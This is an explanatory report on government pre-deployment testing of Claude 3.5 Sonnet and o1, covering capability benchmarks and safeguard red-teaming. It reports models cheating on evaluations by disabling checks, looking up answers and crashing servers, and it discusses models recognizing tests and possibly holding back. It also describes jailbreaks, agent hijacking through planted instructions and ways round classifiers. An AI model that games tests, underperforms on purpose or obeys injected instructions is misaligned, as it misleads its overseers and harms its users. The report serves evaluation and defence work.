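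Evaluators usually treat a score as a lower bound on what a model can do. A high score shows that the model can do at least that much, while a low score may show only that the testers ran out of time. This favors developers more than it might seem to, because low scores are the reassuring ones and a short test supports them least. Longer access and better agents would bring scores closer to what the model can actually do. A developer citing a low score as evidence of safety should show that further effort stopped raising it.

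The comparison with older models has a different weakness. The institutes had tuned their agents mainly to the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they tested GPT-4o and o1-preview with prompts and tools designed for another company's models. For the institutes' purpose, this bias is on the cautious side, because if even a favorable setup gives the new model no clear lead, its release probably adds little danger. The bias would do more harm in a ranking of companies or countries, because it would tend to favor the model the evaluators know best. The institutes say that their figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities".

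They also gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, regardless of price. If one model costs a tenth as much to run as another, a real attacker could give it ten times as many attempts for the same money. Comparing the two by Pass@10 would then understate how useful the cheaper model is.

### Tasks that the model may have seen

Treating a score as a lower bound on a model's ability assumes that the model worked out its answers. It may instead have learned them in training, since developers train large models on vast amounts of internet text. Cybench consists of old competition challenges, and many competitors have posted their solutions online. A model that has memorized a solution can score well without being able to break into an unfamiliar system. Evaluators call this problem contamination.

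UK AISI checked for contamination by comparing the model's results on 15 tasks from a public competition with its results on 32 that UK AISI staff and outside experts had developed privately. The model did slightly worse on the private tasks, as one would expect if the public ones had leaked into its training data. But the two groups also covered different kinds of problem, and the experts who graded the tasks' difficulty knew which ones were public. With so few tasks, UK AISI could not tell how much of the difference came from contamination. It concluded only that contamination did not account for its broad findings, which seems reasonable, since the model also solved many of the easier private tasks.

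Private tasks are the obvious remedy, and NIST is now investing in them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agency's new AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers cannot train on data they have never seen, even by accident. But as with classified testing, outsiders have to trust NIST that the test is fair and free of mistakes.

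### Models that cheat

Agents can also reach the right result in a way the evaluators did not intend, as CAISI found when it searched its old evaluation transcripts in 2025. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the task is supposed to measure and how the evaluators built it. The definition applies even when nobody had told the model that the shortcut was forbidden. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intent, not the model's, is what matters for the measurement.

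The table gives the share of transcripts in which CAISI found that a model had succeeded by cheating. SWE-bench Verified tests whether agents can repair real faults in open-source software, and CVE-Bench tests whether they can exploit known security flaws. CAISI uses its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes some private tasks.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of transcripts, at least |
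|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and written solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the software, in which someone had already fixed the fault | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only satisfied the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the target server with a flood of data instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

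In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data. The server stopped responding, and the scoring program, which checked only for that, recorded a success. Several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic found loopholes of this kind, often in the same tasks.

The rates for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are too small to change anyone's view of a model. On a 40-task benchmark with a standard error of 8 points, a fraction of a percentage point is negligible. The rate for CVE-Bench is more troubling because the benchmark has only 15 tasks, so a few faulty ones can change the score substantially. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, ddkang's announcement of an improved version of that benchmark, reports that closing two loopholes lowered agents' success rates.

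The trend matters more than the rates from 2025. Of the models CAISI checked on Cybench, only OpenAI's o3 and its successor GPT-5 succeeded by looking up solutions, o3 in one case and GPT-5 in three. Four cases are very few, but other evaluators had seen similar behavior. CAISI cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built versions of common benchmarks that no agent could solve without cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable models generally cheated more. Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked their access to Hugging Face, which hosts many of the benchmarks and their answers.

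Failed attempts at cheating were much more common than successful ones. CAISI found that every model it examined had tried to guess at least one Cybench flag from clues in the task description, but none guessed correctly. Some models edited their local copy of the target's code to make the code easier to attack, which had no effect on the real target.

CAISI could not have found all this cheating by hand. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several language models review each transcript alongside a list of known tricks and the intended solution. Each reviewer reports what it found and its confidence from 1 to 10, and the system flags the transcript if the average confidence is at least 5. Staff then checked every apparent case of successful cheating. This check removes false alarms but cannot recover cases that all the reviewers missed,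 so the true rates may be higher than those in the table.

As a result, the center now runs coding evaluations entirely offline. In hacking evaluations, agents may install software and visit approved sites, because a real hacker would look things up and a total ban on internet access would make the model seem less capable than it is. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also reports that staff rewrote unclear instructions. The old Cybench prompts did not tell models not to search for the answers. The old CVE-Bench prompt prohibited looking up further details of the flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the source code of the software it was attacking.

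During this review, CAISI also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access. Two organizations could have published different scores for the same model on it, for a reason neither had reported.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which leading models were asked whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from ordinary use. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Both models and people found tests easier to spot when the transcript showed an agent at work, the format the center uses to test hacking.

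Sometimes evaluators make it easy for a model to tell that it is being tested. In its old CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI warned the model that its actions would be monitored and that it would "fail the interview" if it looked up ready-made exploits.

A capability test can still measure what a model can do when the model recognizes that it is being tested, just as an exam measures what students know as long as they try. The score becomes misleading if the model recognizes the test and performs below its ability, because the evaluators would then record an inability that does not exist. That would make a low score even weaker evidence of safety. Recognition is a more direct problem for tests of how a model behaves, because good conduct under observation may not continue once the model is in use.

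CAISI's study of cheating describes models trying to score higher than they should have. It does not show models holding back, and it did not examine whether they recognized the tests. Both cheating and holding back are reasons to read the transcripts as well as the scores. A reviewer may notice that a model suddenly gave up on a task well within its ability, which a scoring program would record only as a failure.

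### From test tasks to uplift

Even a perfectly measured ability may not translate into harm. The hacking challenges were small, self-contained puzzles with a known solution, whereas an intruder in a company's network has to find a worthwhile target, move between machines and avoid detection. UK AISI rated each task by the skill a person would need to solve it, from "technical non-expert" up to "cybersecurity expert", but cautioned that the tasks might not reflect the work people at those levels really do. The biology questions resembled a real threat even less, because they covered ordinary research skills and US AISI did not test knowledge of biological weapons. Most of them were also easier than real problems in one respect, because they were multiple-choice and the model could eliminate implausible answers.

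The larger difficulty is that a test score measures the model working alone, while most of the concern is about what people could do with its help. Uplift, the gain from a model's help, depends on the person as much as on the model. An expert may gain nothing from a model that answers 90% of questions correctly if they already knew those answers, while a beginner might gain a great deal from a much weaker model that explains each step and helps when something goes wrong.

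UK AISI came a little closer to real conditions by having staff work with the model on three hacking tasks to find the least help it needed to finish. Sometimes they gave it hints about the solution, and sometimes they approved or edited its actions. The result is useful, but it measures how much a skilled person helps the model rather than uplift, which is how much the model helps a person.

To measure uplift directly, which no benchmark can do, researchers usually assign people at random to do a task with or without the model and compare the results. In biology, they might give beginners a harmless laboratory procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. Recruiting participants and running the experiment takes so long that developers may have replaced the model before the results are in. The comparison group is also hard to define now that so many people use AI every day.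 If its members may use last year's models, the study measures what the new model adds to those. If they may use only books and a search engine, it measures the effect of AI as a whole, which will be larger and less informative about any single release.

The center has begun to treat uplift as a subject that needs its own guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guideline in January 2026, acknowledged that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". It recommended them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money, and said that the center expected to publish guidelines for other types of evaluation. NIST released the draft on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. It is an initial public draft and may change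 considerably before NIST adopts it.

Better guidance will not make uplift studies much faster, so they will rarely fit into the period before a release. The center can still run one after the release, and the developer could then strengthen the model's safeguards if the results were bad.

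## What the two joint tests found about capabilities

US AISI and UK AISI published the results of two joint pre-deployment tests in late 2024, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Neither model was far ahead of models already available. Claude outscored its predecessor on most tests, usually by a little. OpenAI's o1 performed much like the models before it, except on cryptography puzzles, where it solved three that no other model had. Both models are now two years old, and current models score far higher.

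### How the institutes divided the work

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the Claude exercise as parallel testing. The o1 exercise was also parallel, so "joint" overstates how closely the institutes worked together. US AISI ran three public benchmarks: LAB-Bench for biology, Cybench for hacking and MLAgentBench for AI development. UK AISI ran its own collections of hacking and software tasks, some private and some public. Both institutes also tested Claude's safeguards, but the o1 report covers only capabilities.

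UK AISI withheld its biology findings for both models. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the public summary of the first test, notes that UK AISI was not publishing them "at this time" and gives no reason. All the published biology results from the joint tests therefore come from an American test of ordinary research skills. If the British tests covered dangerous pathogens, there was an obvious case for keeping them private, but the published results would then be less relevant than the withheld ones.

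According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The hacking specialists read transcripts of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. The technical report does not include those opinions, which would have been more useful than more precise scores.

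The institutes gave both developers the findings before release but published them only afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings 13 days later, on 18 December.

### Biology

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about the practical work of biological research. It had 1,967 questions in eight categories at the time, and US AISI used five of the categories:

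- SeqQA: 600 questions about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences.
- CloningScenarios: 33 long problems about joining pieces of DNA into new molecules.
- ProtocolQA: 108 questions about finding and fixing faults in laboratory procedures.
- FigQA and TableQA: 181 questions about figures and 244 about tables from research papers.

US AISI chose this benchmark because models already performed at or near expert level on many tests of textbook knowledge, so slightly higher scores on those tests would have revealed little. It considered the first three categories the most relevant to biological risk because people who work with pathogens need the skills those categories test.

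LAB-Bench also gave US AISI a human baseline, taken from the answers of PhD-level biologists. These experts could use outside software on the sequence and cloning questions, so to make the comparison fairer, US AISI gave the models a Python interpreter for those two categories, with standard packages for handling sequences and designing cloning experiments.

With these tools, Claude did slightly better than the experts on SeqQA and better than every reference model. It was about level with the experts on tables, and well below them on cloning, laboratory procedures and figures. Without tools, it reached expert level only on tables. The institutes showed these scores as bar charts without exact values, so the size of Claude's lead on SeqQA has to be estimated from the charts.

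The SeqQA result is less alarming than it may sound, because many of the test's questions call for calculations that biologists have long had software to do, such as working out how many pieces an enzyme will cut a strand of DNA into. Language models are poor at counting letters, but a few lines of code can do it exactly, and Claude evidently wrote the right code. That ability is useful to a beginner who cannot program.

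With tools, OpenAI's o1 came close to the experts on SeqQA but did not match them. It also scored below them on cloning, procedures and figures, and about the same on tables. US AISI and UK AISI raised its cloning score to the experts' level by having it answer each question 20 times and taking its most frequent answer. Unlike Pass@N, this method does not require the user to recognize a correct answer, so a novice could use it. However, the cloning category has only 33 questions, so the standard error is up to about 9 percentage points. US AISI did not try the method on the 600 SeqQA questions because of the cost.

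In the o1 test, US AISI also checked how much the multiple-choice format helped the models. It rewrote five types of SeqQA question, 40 of each, so that the models had to write their own answers. Both o1 and the reference models generally did worse on four of the five types. The exception was counting the fragments that an enzyme produces, where a list of options reveals little about the answer.

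Many of o1's wrong answers in this format were off by one, such as giving the length of a DNA fragment as 380 when the answer key had 379. An error that small would rarely matter in a laboratory, so the strict grading probably understated o1's practical ability, while the multiple-choice version overstated it.

US AISI remained uncertain how o1's biological capabilities would translate into real-world risks, and it wanted laboratory uplift studies.

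### Hacking: Cybench

Cybench contains 40 professional-level challenges, 15 of which are cryptography puzzles. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) reports how long the first human team to solve each one took, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, which gives a rough scale of difficulty.

Cybench reported in August 2024 that no model working without hints had solved a challenge that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Within months, US AISI got further with some of the same models. GPT-4o and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team 75 minutes, though only once in ten attempts. The models had changed little, if at all, but US AISI had built its own agent, fixed faults in some challenges and allowed ten attempts. The August results therefore understated what these models could do.

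Anthropic's upgraded Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges in at least one of ten attempts, no measurable improvement on its predecessor, which solved 14. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of o1 released in September, also solved 14, and GPT-4o solved 12.

OpenAI's o1 solved 18 challenges, including every one that any reference model solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them did. The first human teams to solve those three took 36, 42 and 65 minutes. The model solved one of the three on every attempt, another on three attempts and the last only once. It also made better use of long runs, and kept finding new solutions after the other models had largely stopped.

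None of the models in either test solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes.

### Hacking: the British tasks

UK AISI's 47 tasks were easier on the whole. It rated most of them at the level of either a "technical non-expert", someone like a software engineer who knows little about security, or a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Few were rated higher, and none tested the skills of a state-backed team.

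US AISI and UK AISI report that Claude solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks within ten attempts, compared with 82% for its predecessor and 52% for GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice tasks the figures were 36%, 29% and zero. Every model failed the three tasks rated above apprentice level.

Claude improved mostly at exploiting flaws. It succeeded 82% of the time on the non-expert exploitation tasks, compared with 59% for the earlier version. The two versions were about equal at finding flaws.

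UK AISI then gave Claude human help on tasks it had failed, which showed more clearly than the scores where it fell short. One task required exploiting three flaws. Claude consistently found two of them but made no progress on the core of the task, an attack on the cryptography, even with extra hints. On another task, it could not write a working attack even after staff supplied the correct strategy and part of the code. A third task involved corrupting a network's address records to redirect victims. Claude produced a correct plan but could not carry it out. An attacker using this model for such tasks would have needed enough skill to complete the attack themselves.

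OpenAI's o1 did slightly worse than Claude here, solving 79% of the non-expert tasks while Claude again solved 90%. The technical report gives two scores for o1 on the apprentice tasks, which now numbered 13. Its opening summary gives 46%, equal to Claude's score, but its detailed results and the public summary give 36%. The two scores differ by about one task. The lower one is probably intended, although no whole number of successes out of 13 comes to 36%.

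The two institutes ranked the models differently, with o1 ahead of Claude on Cybench and behind it on the British tasks. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. Cybench has many cryptography puzzles, which suit a model trained to reason at length, as o1 was, while the British tasks focused on finding and exploiting flaws and on operating networks and computers. UK AISI said that it had too little time to determine the upper limit of o1's abilities.

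### Software and AI development

The institutes tested how well the models could do AI development because models with this ability may speed up AI progress, and because a model that is poor at hacking might still help someone build one that is good at it.

MLAgentBench gives an agent a machine learning problem and usually a working but mediocre solution, which the agent must improve. One task is to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. US AISI used nine of the thirteen tasks and left out those with little or no starting code. It scored each on a scale where the starting solution counts as 0% and the best known human result as 100%. If a program starts at 60% accuracy and the best human entry reaches 90%, an agent that raises the program's accuracy to 75% scores 50%.

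Claude averaged 57%. The best reference model, Claude's predecessor, averaged 48% according to the report's summary but 46% according to its detailed results. In the o1 test a month later, o1 averaged 48%, while o1-preview and Claude each averaged 49%. The o1 report describes nine tasks but gives results for only eight, and doesn't explain why the ninth, predicting house prices, is missing.

An agent's best score may be more useful than its average for this kind of work, because a developer can run the agent ten times and keep the best program. With the best of ten attempts counted, o1 scored 81%, o1-preview 78% and Claude 73%, so all three got most of the way from a mediocre solution to the best human one.

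US AISI's problems, however, included several long-used datasets, such as one of small images and one of film reviews. *MLAgentBench*, by Huang, Vora and colleagues, had found that its best agent succeeded every time on some well-established datasets but never on some recent competitions, which may have appeared after the model's training. US AISI's scores may therefore overstate how well the models would have handled a new problem.

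UK AISI used 14 groups of tasks, about half adapted from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own. Each task would take an expert between five minutes and 20 hours. The tasks covered software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, which included questions that require searching the web.

In software engineering, Claude succeeded in 66% of attempts and its predecessor in 64%. In general reasoning, Claude scored 47% and the best reference model, GPT-4o, scored 35%. Most of that lead came from tasks about whether a business activity is profitable, where Claude scored 87% and GPT-4o 37%. Without those tasks, the lead shrinks from 12 points to about 5. All the models scored close to zero on the machine learning tasks, which take an expert an hour or more.

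UK AISI's staff also looked at how Claude worked. On a task that involved removing duplicates from a million pairs of sentences, it tried more approaches than the other models. But it never tested a program on a small sample before submitting it, and it tended to pursue a plausible solution without first investigating the problem.

OpenAI's o1 scored about the same as o1-preview in general reasoning (57% against 58%) but only 50% in software engineering, where Claude scored 67%. The largest gap was on tasks with faulty tools, in which the agent has to notice that a tool is giving wrong results and work around it. Claude and o1-preview both succeeded more than 70% of the time, while o1 succeeded only 24% of the time.

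The o1 score may be partly due to the version OpenAI supplied, an early one that often made errors in calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their agents to help it recover from these errors, and warned that a version better adapted to tools might do better on many of the tests. They did not say how the released o1 compared. This was the only published test of o1 by either government before its release.

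### Which differences exceed the noise

The table compares each new model with the best reference model tested in the same round. Figures are percentages, each followed by one standard error. The institutes published the standard errors for MLAgentBench and for o1's round of Cybench. The rest are approximations calculated from the scores and the number of tasks (or task groups, in the last two rows).

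| Test | Run by | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Pass@10 | US AISI | 32.5 ± 7.5 | 35.0 ± 7.6 (earlier Claude, o1-preview) | 45.0 ± 8.0 | 35.0 ± 7.6 (Claude, o1-preview) |
| Hacking, non-expert level, Pass@10 | UK AISI | 90 ± 6 | 82 ± 7 (earlier Claude) | 79 ± 8 | 90 ± 6 (Claude) |
| Hacking, apprentice level, Pass@10 | UK AISI | 36 ± 13 | 29 ± 13 (earlier Claude) | 36 ± 14 | 46 ± 14 (Claude) |
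| MLAgentBench, average score | US AISI | 57.3 ± 7.3 | 46.2 ± 5.3 (earlier Claude) | 47.7 ± 4.0 | 48.7 ± 6.9 (o1-preview) |
| Software engineering, Pass@1 | UK AISI | 66 ± 12 | 64 ± 9 (earlier Claude) | 50 ± 12 | 67 ± 12 (Claude) |
| General reasoning, Pass@1 | UK AISI | 47 ± 13 | 35 ± 11 (GPT-4o) | 57 ± 8 | 58 ± 8 (o1-preview) |

None of these gaps is statistically significant, assuming the scores are independent. Two of o1's results look more interesting when compared task by task.

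On Cybench, o1 solved all 14 challenges that Claude solved and four others. This lead could be due to chance, because if two equally good models disagreed on four challenges, all four would favor the same model one time in eight. But nearly all of o1's extra successes were in cryptography, and it solved one of those puzzles in all ten attempts, while no other model solved it at all. The institutes were therefore probably right to single out cryptography as a real new ability.

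The other is o1's weakness in software engineering. It trailed Claude in six of the seven groups of tasks and tied in the seventh. That is unlikely to be luck, and the trouble with tools is a more plausible explanation.

The gaps with GPT-4o are much clearer. Claude scored 90% on the non-expert hacking tasks, while GPT-4o scored 52%. Both new models also beat GPT-4o on MLAgentBench, where it scored less than 25% in both rounds. These differences are much too large to be noise. But they did not mean that Claude or o1 posed a new danger, because the earlier Claude was already on sale and had done nearly as well on the hacking tasks.

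The institutes tested the upgraded Claude twice, as the new model in the first round and as a reference model in the second, so comparing its scores is a more direct way to judge the noise. Its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35%, its apprentice-level hacking score rose from 36% to 46%, and its MLAgentBench average fell from 57% to 49%. The missing house-price task does not explain the fall, since Claude had averaged 58% on the other eight tasks in the first round. On one British task, building a fake copy of Anthropic's interface that steals users' access keys, its success rate rose from 20% to 60%.

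Anthropic had not released a new version in between, but the evaluators had changed other things, such as the agents' message and time limits, the number of attempts and some of the tasks. Claude's scores in the main categories changed by up to 10 points between the two tests, about as much as most of the gaps between Claude or o1 and the best reference model. Claude and o1 were level at AI development when the institutes ran both under the same conditions, although comparing Claude's 57% from November with o1's 48% from December would have made Claude look clearly better.

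### How developers and outsiders read the results

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published on the day of the model's release, says only, in one sentence, that both institutes had tested a version of the model and that the results were not in the document. The findings became public almost two weeks later. Neither technical report includes a response from the developer.

The biology result alarmed outside readers most. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, stressed that Claude with tools could match and sometimes exceed experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. The group argued that this could help malicious actors engineer harmful biological agents, especially since the testers had also bypassed the model's safeguards. It wanted Congress to formally authorize US AISI.

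The group reported the result correctly but overstated what it showed. Claude beat the experts in one category of five, on multiple-choice questions, with software doing the calculations. It did much worse than they did on cloning and laboratory procedures, which are closer to what a person would need to make something dangerous. The test also excluded knowledge of biological weapons, so it gave no evidence for or against the group's fear. The piece is better supported where it repeats the institutes' warning that users would find more ways past the safeguards than the testers had.

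Others had worried that testers were not getting enough access to find dangerous abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the June version of the model, inferred that UK AISI had received only the shallowest access to it. An evaluator with so little access might miss abilities that users would later draw out. The October test partly answers this concern. US AISI had a version of the upgraded Claude that would not refuse requests, but reports using it only to grade answers in the safeguard tests. Refusals probably had little effect on the capability scores anyway, since few models would decline to read a table or solve a competition puzzle.

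### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

Cybench no longer distinguishes between leading models. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of the 35 challenges it was given on all ten attempts. The company left out the other five challenges because of technical constraints, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models. Eighteen months earlier, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved about a quarter of the full set on an average attempt.

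RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that capture-the-flag challenges may also be approaching saturation, where the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them. RAND recommended tests in which defenders try to stop the attack. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported in July that several companies were building more realistic tests, including one by the testing laboratory Irregular that covers breaking into a restricted network.

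UK AISI now measures capability by the length of task that a model can complete reliably. A chart described in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows o1 near the bottom of a scale from six minutes to four days. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

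*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have come close to perfect scores or passed human experts in several LAB-Bench categories, including cloning. However, it repeats an old warning about the quality of the human baseline for cloning, which also applies to the finding that o1 matched the experts on cloning in 2024. Models in 2026 still had difficulty looking up entries in biological databases, a category that US AISI left out of its main test.

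Their new benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks and corrects several of the faults US AISI ran into. Models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. They may have to find a sequence in a database or read it from a file, whereas the old benchmark printed it in the question. For cloning tasks, they must design a complete procedure, which software simulates to check whether it would work. Accuracy was between 26 and 46 percentage points lower than on the original, depending on the model and type of task.

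Researchers soon had larger tests of AI development than MLAgentBench. *MLE-bench* draws on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve machine learning problems. In its first round of results, the best agent used o1-preview and earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. The same model's result on US AISI's selection of tasks was 49%, but the two scales are not comparable.

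In UK AISI's tests of late 2024, neither Claude nor o1 ever completed the task of removing duplicate sentences, which takes an expert about six hours. By 2026 the tasks had become much longer. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the researchers' five key insights. The testers estimated, from a simplified version of the task, that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to do the same.

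## Tests of safeguards and what developers changed

In the same round of testing, US AISI and UK AISI tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with harmful requests that Anthropic had trained it to refuse. Using attacks based largely on published techniques, both institutes succeeded with most of the requests they tried.

### What a safeguard test measures

A good safeguard evaluation has to score both whether a model complies with a harmful request and whether its answer is useful. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to do so, and one that complies may give instructions that would never work.

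Attackers use jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Developers usually defend a model in layers. They train it to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block suspicious ones. They can also ban users. The 2024 test did not cover bans or other measures outside the AI system, so US AISI and UK AISI drew no conclusion about the overall risk of misuse.

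### The attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI took its requests from three categories of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and other illegal activities. Staff first made each request without a jailbreak, then repeated it with four different jailbreaks, which they changed little or not at all.

A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5. A refusal or an empty answer scored 1, an accurate outline with gaps scored 3, and an exceptionally complete answer scored 5. US AISI checked this grader against 50 answers that staff had graded. Without a jailbreak, 98% of Claude's answers scored 1. With each of the four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5, and at least 14% scored 5. The jailbreaks worked in all three categories.

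This effect is far too large to be noise, but the scores are better evidence of compliance than of danger. The grader was given only the request and the answer, so it could not reliably distinguish a correct procedure from a convincing but wrong one. US AISI acknowledged that requests tailored to the most serious kinds of misuse would give more direct evidence. It did not measure how much time or knowledge an attacker would need to devise such a jailbreak.

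UK AISI ran a separate test using HarmBench and a private set of requests for help with crimes, which it had developed in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It measured the share of requests that the model complied with, either on a single attempt or at least once in several attempts. The table shows the results for two attacks.

| Attack | Requests | Earlier Claude, one attempt | Upgraded Claude, one attempt | Upgraded Claude, five attempts |
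|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | HarmBench | 98.7% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| A | Criminal activity | 97.1% | 71.8% | 85.3% |
| B | HarmBench | 25.0% | 35.7% | 60.7% |

The tests showed no consistent improvement in safeguards between the two versions of Claude. The upgraded model resisted attack A better than its predecessor, but UK AISI had tuned that attack on the earlier version, so the result does not necessarily mean that the safeguards had improved. The upgraded model did worse against attack B. A third attack succeeded within 20 attempts on 53% of requests to the earlier model and 19% of requests to the upgraded one.

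UK AISI also checked whether attack A made the model less capable, since some jailbreaks get a model to comply but worsen its answers. On harmless graduate-level science questions, Claude scored 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it.

The safeguards were just as weak when Claude worked as an agent. UK AISI tested this with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with simulated tools that it had developed with the AI security company Gray Swan. A simple attack raised the share of tasks the agent complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other public models.

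The Center for AI Policy, already alarmed by the biology results, argued that in any other industry, a company whose key product failed major safety tests would face a recall, delay its next version, and invest more in safety. It also pointed out that Anthropic had a reputation for being more careful than its competitors, and asked what risks the others were introducing.

The group was right that nothing forced Anthropic to act on the findings. However, a recall would have done little good, because the earlier Claude was already on sale and was at least as easy to attack with the most effective method. The group's question about less careful companies was better, but no outsider could answer it from a test of one company's model.

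### Hijacked agents

A jailbreak comes from the user, but an attacker can also hide harmful instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads as it works. If the agent follows them, the attacker has hijacked it, and the victim is usually the agent's user. Security researchers also call this indirect prompt injection.

CAISI first published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025, when the center was still US AISI. It tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent in AgentDojo, a public test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings: office work, travel booking, a workplace chat service and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task but encounters planted instructions to do something else. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

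Claude was among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time in the office setting. US AISI and UK AISI staff then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the testers had not designed them for.

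The model and its safeguards stayed the same, so the rise from 11% to 81% came only from the testers' effort. A developer who had run only the standard attacks would have thought the agent fairly secure. A low attack success rate may mean only that nobody has tried hard enough, much as a low capability score may mean that the testers ran out of time.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five of the attackers' tasks, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. As on Cybench, the benefit of extra attempts was limited, evidently because the agent resisted some attacks nearly every time. The average did not reflect how much harm each task could do. One task was to send a harmless email, while another, which had a high success rate, was to run a malicious program that could give an attacker a way into the user's computer.

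The center later helped analyze a much larger exercise, a public competition that Gray Swan hosted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Participants hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Success rates differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more secure.

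CAISI also found that attacks that worked on well-defended models often worked on less well-defended ones, but not the other way around. An attacker who breaks into the best-defended agent may therefore be able to reuse the method widely.

The organizers gave each developer the data on attacks against its own models, and gave CAISI and UK AISI the full data. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the paper's authors, so the assessment was not entirely independent. The competition has since become a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026 and includes CAISI among the partners.

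### Anthropic's classifiers

By 2025 the center was working with developers over months instead of testing a finished model once. On 12 September that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of this work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. They ran these tests on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release.

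The testers had far more help than an ordinary attacker would have. Anthropic gave them prototypes of the safeguards, documents on how they worked and lists of weaknesses it already knew about. It also provided versions of the models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defenses. They could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had helped. Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day during critical phases.

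Anthropic reported that hidden instructions could make an early classifier miss harmful content, and that testers could disguise requests so that the system failed to recognize them. It said the testers also found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. More recently, they had built software that improved attacks automatically and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

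Anthropic patched the weakness to hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised requests. One universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, because blocking that single attack would not have stopped similar ones. This is the best example in either account of a test changing a product's design, but Anthropic gave no success rates from before or after the change. It also did not say which government's testers found which weaknesses, so CAISI's contribution is unclear.

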